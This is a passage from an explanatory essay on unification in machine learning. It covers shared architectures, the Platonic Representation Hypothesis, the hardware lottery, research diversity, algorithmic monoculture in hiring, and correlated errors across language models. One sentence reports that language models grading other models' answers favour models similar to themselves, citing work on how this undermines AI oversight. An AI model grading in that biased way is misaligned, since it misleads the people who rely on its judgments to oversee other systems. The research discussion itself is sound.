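Fishman and Hancox-Li find little support for the argument that a single architecture could do whatever a brain does because brains and artificial networks share an underlying nature. The argument parallels one in physics, where one theory is expected to cover magnets and stars because both consist of the same particles. In 1998 the cognitive scientist Randall O'Reilly listed six minimum properties of a biologically realistic network, and the artificial networks of the time had two: they spread each concept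 over many units, and they learned from their errors. Later networks have come hardly any closer. Backpropagation changes each weight using information from the whole network, whereas biological neurons seem to learn from local signals. Convolutional networks were inspired by the visual cortex, but vision researchers moved on to the transformer, which came out of attempts to improve translation.

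That rules out the brain as a common basis, but there could be others. Wilson's proposed basis is that real data of all kinds tend to have short descriptions, which doesn't require a network to resemble a brain.

Unification can also explain why things happen, as when the kinetic theory of gases showed why several separate gas laws hold. A shared architecture would explain success at both translation and vision in this way only if it used the same internal mechanisms for both. The Stanford report on foundation models describes two extremes. A model might use a few general mechanisms, such as one for comparing quantities, in many tasks, or it might amount to many unrelated models combined into one. In 2022, Fishman and Hancox-Li thought it unclear where real models lay between these extremes.

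Philosophers also value simplicity, because a simpler theory may be more likely to be true. This argument applies better to the method than to the trained model. A transformer takes little code to define, but a trained one can have billions of weights. A model that covers many tasks is also usually more complex than each specialised model it replaces. It is unclear, too, what it would mean for such a model to be true, since its developers select it for accurate predictions.

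Fishman and Hancox-Li accept that a shared set of tools is a benefit of relying on one method. Historians of science use the term "trading zone" for a setting where people from different fields cooperate through a common tool without agreeing on everything else. Masked pretraining and FlashAttention, for example, both passed from language to vision.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. As *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) summarises it, separately trained networks may converge on the same statistical model of reality even when their data, architectures and training differ. They would then share much more than tools. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of objects on a cave wall. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are two kinds of shadow cast by the same objects.

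To test this, researchers can give photographs to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model, then check whether both models place the same items close together. One common measure is

alignment = average over all items i of |N_f(i) ∩ N_g(i)| / k

where N_f(i) is the set of the k items nearest to item i in model f, and N_g(i) is the same for model g. If k is 10 and a photograph of a beach shares three of its ten neighbours with its caption, the pair scores 0.3. With 1,000 pairs, chance would give about 0.01. According to *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025), Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models align more closely with larger vision models.

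Some of this alignment may have other causes. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses a challenge by Gröger and colleagues, who suspect that part of the alignment is spurious correlation. Architecture may also contribute. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured the similarity of language models on a scale from 0 to 1 and found that untrained networks, whose weights are random, scored 0.864, while trained ones scored 0.612. Untrained networks have learned nothing from data, so a high score alone isn't evidence of shared knowledge. This doesn't show that the trained networks' similarity comes only from their architecture, because training changes what a network computes.

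Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, warn that a network's depth and width can distort alignment scores. They still find that more capable models, including newer ones, align better, provided that the captions are clean and informative. But a vision model and a language model remain much less alike than two models of the same kind of data.

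The argument about explanation requires networks to share mechanisms as well as representations, and the evidence that they do is mixed. *Convergence Without Understanding* found that the similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the model settles on an answer, and was strongest on hard problems where reasoning failed. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) studies how representations affect the output. For each word, it finds the internal vector that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. The vectors of vision and language models roughly match after a single rotation, which preserves all distances. Adding a rotated vector from a text-only model to a vision-language model's representation of one region of a picture changed the object that the model reported in that region and nowhere else. An intervention like this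 is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than a similarity score is. However, naming an object is much simpler than solving a hard problem, so networks could share a mechanism for naming objects without sharing one for solving hard problems.

The hypothesis also matters for the risks of unification, which depend on why networks become more alike. If they become alike because they were trained on the same text and share a design, they may make the same mistakes, so a second network is a poor check on the first. This is less of a concern if they are all getting closer to the truth, since their remaining mistakes may still differ.

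### Path dependence and the hardware lottery

A field is path dependent if its early choices make it hard to change direction later, whatever the merits of the alternatives. The QWERTY keyboard is the usual example. In machine learning, Fishman and Hancox-Li point to the years of work that have gone into neural network software and to researchers' experience of getting neural networks to work. Someone who wants to build a Bayesian image classifier has much less software and experience to draw on, so the method will look worse than it might after a similar amount of work.

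In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker described one form of path dependence as a hardware lottery. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, explain that whether researchers adopt a method depends on the available hardware, software and data as well as on the method's merits. Deep learning won this lottery when graphics processors became fast enough, and its success then attracted investment in more data and computing for the same method. Spiking networks, whose units respond only when their input changes, use much less energy but run poorly on standard chips. Fishman and Hancox-Li say this hardware problem is a large part of why spiking networks never caught on.

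They also cite a review of metric learning, in which a network learns how similar two items are. The reviewers found that a decade of supposedly better methods had brought very little progress after allowing for the growth in computing power. Another example is ConvNeXt, which caught up with transformers by borrowing their refinements.

Path dependence makes change slow and expensive but not impossible. The hybrid language models of 2025 and 2026 moved away from pure attention, but only by adding recurrent layers that graphics processors could train in parallel, as one would expect from Hooker's argument. A method that needed a different kind of chip would be harder to adopt.

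The history of deep learning is a good argument for continuing to research unfashionable methods. Vision researchers could switch to deep learning quickly after 2012 because a few groups had kept working on neural networks. Klinger and colleagues cite economic models in which researchers have too little incentive to do this, because everyone benefits when an alternative is preserved but the burden of preserving it falls on only a few.

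### Has research become narrower?

Klinger and colleagues tried to measure the variety of research directly. They searched 1.84 million papers from the preprint server arXiv, posted up to August 2020, for work on artificial intelligence, and used a program to sort its vocabulary into topics. After they removed vague ones, 557 topics remained. One of their measures of diversity is

D = Σ_{i≠j} pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

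where pᵢ is topic i's share of the research and dᵢⱼ is the distance between two topics, which is small if they often occur in the same papers. Suppose there are only two topics, translation and robotics, at a distance of 1. If each has half of the research, D is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If translation has 90%, D falls to 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. They also used a measure of how evenly research is distributed over topics, and one that adds up distances however few papers a topic has.

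The two measures that account for a topic's share rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. The third grew earlier, then levelled off. Other ways of selecting papers and finding topics gave broadly similar results, with a decline in some cases.

This is better evidence of stagnation than of narrowing, and it concerns topics, which include both methods, such as "recurrent networks", and subjects, such as "MRI scans". D could rise even if everybody used the same network, as long as they applied it to a growing range of subjects. Something like this may have happened after 2012, when diversity grew just as deep learning was displacing other methods. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues later counted methods and found that hand-crafted features almost disappeared from vision papers over the same decade. Klinger and colleagues' data also end two months before the Vision Transformer appeared,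 so they miss most of the transformer's spread beyond language.

Their comparison of companies with other institutions seems clearer at first. In repeated samples of 1,000 papers, research involving companies was less diverse by every measure. It concentrated on subjects such as advertising, recommendations and graphics processors, while universities did relatively more work on medicine, ethics and methods other than deep learning.

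The difference is less certain for individual organisations. The group compared 188 of them over three years, allowing for how much each published. Only 5 of the 18 estimates of a company effect were more than twice their standard error, though all five indicated narrower research at companies. Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest institutions, along with Google and Microsoft. These rankings are very uncertain, but they suggest that being at the centre of the field may matter as much as being a company.

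### Opacity

Fishman and Hancox-Li expect unified models to be harder to understand. People could often interpret hand-designed features, but end-to-end learning removed them. Models that combine text with pictures are even harder to understand. This difficulty can be an ethical problem as well as a technical one, for example if a bank has to explain why it refused a loan.

Most of the opacity comes from learning the features, so it would remain even if each field used a different deep network. A shared architecture may even help, because a technique for looking inside one network can then work on others. The technique in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* applies to both language models and image classifiers. Hand-built systems weren't always transparent either, since nobody could learn much from reading the very long lists of numbers in a SIFT-based detector.

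### How a more accurate algorithm can lower the quality of decisions

People often compare a shared algorithm to a single crop, which does well until a disease arrives. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without such a shock.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the applicants using its own recruiter or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The algorithm is more accurate than a recruiter, but the two recruiters make their mistakes independently. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant on its list still available.

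Here is an invented example. One of three applicants is excellent and the other two are equally poor. The algorithm puts the excellent applicant first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%. For a recruiter, the figures are 60%, 20% and 20%. A firm's chances of hiring the excellent applicant are then:

| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 44% | 40.5% |
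| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm is better off with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 42.5% chance, compared with 44% if both had kept their recruiters.

The loss comes from the firm that hires second. With the shared algorithm, it gets the excellent applicant only if they are second on the list, so one of the two firms hires them in 70% + 15% = 85% of cases. With recruiters, the first firm misses the excellent applicant 40% of the time. The second firm, using its own independent list, then hires them 70% of the time, because the first firm has already taken one of the poor applicants. One of the firms therefore hires the excellent applicant in 60% + 0.4 × 70% = 88% of cases.

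Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate two competing firms' recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose, even though they would do better overall if both relied on their recruiters. The proof assumes that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. It also assumes that the firm that hires second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate.

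The 2021 paper did not show how large the loss can be. Robert Kleinberg (not Jon Kleinberg, who co-wrote the 2021 paper), Sinanaj and Tardos extended the model to any number of firms and sources of advice in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026). They proved that the best possible arrangement is worth at most twice what firms achieve when each pursues its own interest. In the example above, the best arrangement is for only one firm to use the algorithm. The chance that one of the firms hires the excellent applicant is then 91%, compared with 85% when both use it, which is 1.07 times as high.

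Kleinberg and colleagues call their answer reassuring, but it still allows a loss of half the possible value. They also assume, roughly, that a ranking is more likely to put any two applicants in the right order than in the wrong one. If an algorithm is systematically biased against good applicants, the loss can grow without limit.

### Applicants whom every firm rejects

An average of this kind gives little information about the people firms turn away. Fishman and Hancox-Li draw on an argument by the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman. One arbitrary rejection may do an applicant little harm, but if every employer uses the same arbitrary rule, it can exclude the applicant from a whole occupation.

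The ratio H from *Picking on the Same Person* divides the share of people rejected everywhere by the share expected if errors were independent. If three firms each wrongly reject 20% of applicants, independent errors would shut 0.8% of applicants out of all three, while a shared model would shut out 20%, so H would be 0.2 / 0.008 = 25. Values of H need to be compared with care because the maximum is higher when the error rate is lower. The animal shelters with a shared model had an H of 100 at an error rate of 10%.

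Bommasani and colleagues found that models trained on shared data are more likely to fail the same people. Each model predicted something different about a person, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. The researchers trained the models either on the same set of records or on separate sets drawn from the same source. Error rates were nearly identical in both cases, so checking only accuracy would have missed the increase in shared failures. Comparing racial groups would also have missed most of it, because the failures were concentrated on particular individuals much more than on groups.

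In another experiment, the group trained vision transformers to recognise earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, starting either from random weights or from CLIP, a shared foundation model. To their surprise, the networks trained from scratch had the most uniform failures. The group suggests that CLIP's much broader training data kept the networks that started from it from learning the peculiarities of the celebrity photographs. Architecture can't explain the difference, because every network had the same one.

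### How often language models make the same mistake

Scientists have more confidence in a result if several methods produce it, even when they aren't sure which method to trust. Fishman and Hancox-Li worry that a field with only one method loses this check. Researchers can test how much of it remains by giving the same questions to language models from many companies.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. It counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Models from the same company matched more often, as did models with the same base architecture. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies.

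In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy and uses the probability each model gives to every option. They also found that language models grading other models' answers favour models similar to themselves.

Later studies examined other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) used legal questions, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) used forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, and calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

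n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

Here n is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With n = 9 and φ = 0.391, n_eff is 2.18.

| Source | Quantity | Models | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 71 models | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 33% by chance |
| Kim and colleagues, 349 models | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 13% by chance |
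| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | Same wrong answer among models that are wrong | 87% | – |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Correlation of forecasting errors | 0.77 | 0.1 to 0.3 among people |
| Kohli | Independent votes in a panel of nine, three datasets | 2.2 to 2.5 | 4.0 to 5.8 for ten people, estimated |

Comparisons with chance probably exaggerate the problem, because both people and models are more likely to give some wrong answers than others. Comparisons with people are more informative, and they also show that models' errors are more alike than people's. In Kohli's test, however, the "right" answer was the majority opinion of 100 people, so some of the errors may have been reasonable disagreements. On the first dataset, when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent voters. Choosing models from different companies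 barely helped, and the most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

Models can also all fail on the same question more often than the correlations between pairs of models would predict. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the pairs. No method of choosing among their answers could therefore be right on more than 94.8% of the problems. The estimate is rough because there were so few cases, and an error in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model. The models never all failed on a multiple-choice science question, but without the options they all failed on 12.7%. With dozens of models and only a few options, at least one model is likely to pick the right answer by luck.

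A vote among models can do worse than the best of them. On Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Fishman and Hancox-Li cite a theorem that a diverse group of problem solvers can beat a group of individually better ones, and the objection that real experts can beat the diverse group. The Colombian law results fit the objection. But when Chen compared groups of equal quality, the group whose errors were less similar did better, so variety helps if it doesn't reduce the models' accuracy.

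This bears on how the hospital should choose its second model. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, independent models would both accept 4%. With ρ = 0.36, the figure is 9.8%, and with ρ = 0.26 it is 8.2%. In their tests of 15 models, pairing different model families lowered the correlation by about this much, from 0.36 to 0.26. The rate of shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the models' internal states it rose slightly. A more accurate second model would usually do the hospital more good than one from a different company.

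These studies show that using different companies' models provides less of a check than one might hope. But nearly all the models are transformers trained on overlapping collections of text, so the studies can't show how much of the similarity comes from the architecture.

### Who gains from sharing

Shared decisions have some advantages even in hiring. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate real résumés against real job descriptions, and simulated several labour markets. In the simplest, 20 firms each used a language model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, if the firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job.

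In a fuller simulation, each firm had one vacancy and successful applicants could choose between offers. When all firms used the same model, they were less likely to hire the best applicants than when they used different models. But the applicants who found jobs got jobs they liked better, because anyone one firm wanted had offers from the others too. Sending 30 applications instead of one only doubled an applicant's chances under a single model, but made them seven times higher when firms chose at random, so a shared model gave less of an advantage to people with time to apply everywhere. The firms did best with the latest models from different companies, which made similar mistakes but were individually more accurate.

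Sharing also lets an improvement reach everyone quickly. Fishman and Hancox-Li compare open models to open-source software, where many people can look for security flaws or discriminatory behaviour in the same program. Their counterexample is log4j, a free component that a great many programs used to record their activity. In 2021 it turned out to have a serious flaw that reviewers had missed, which put every system that used it at risk. A company that runs a language model on its own servers can correct such a flaw for all its customers at once, but a hospital that has downloaded and fine-tuned a model must find out about the correction, apply it and repeat its tests.
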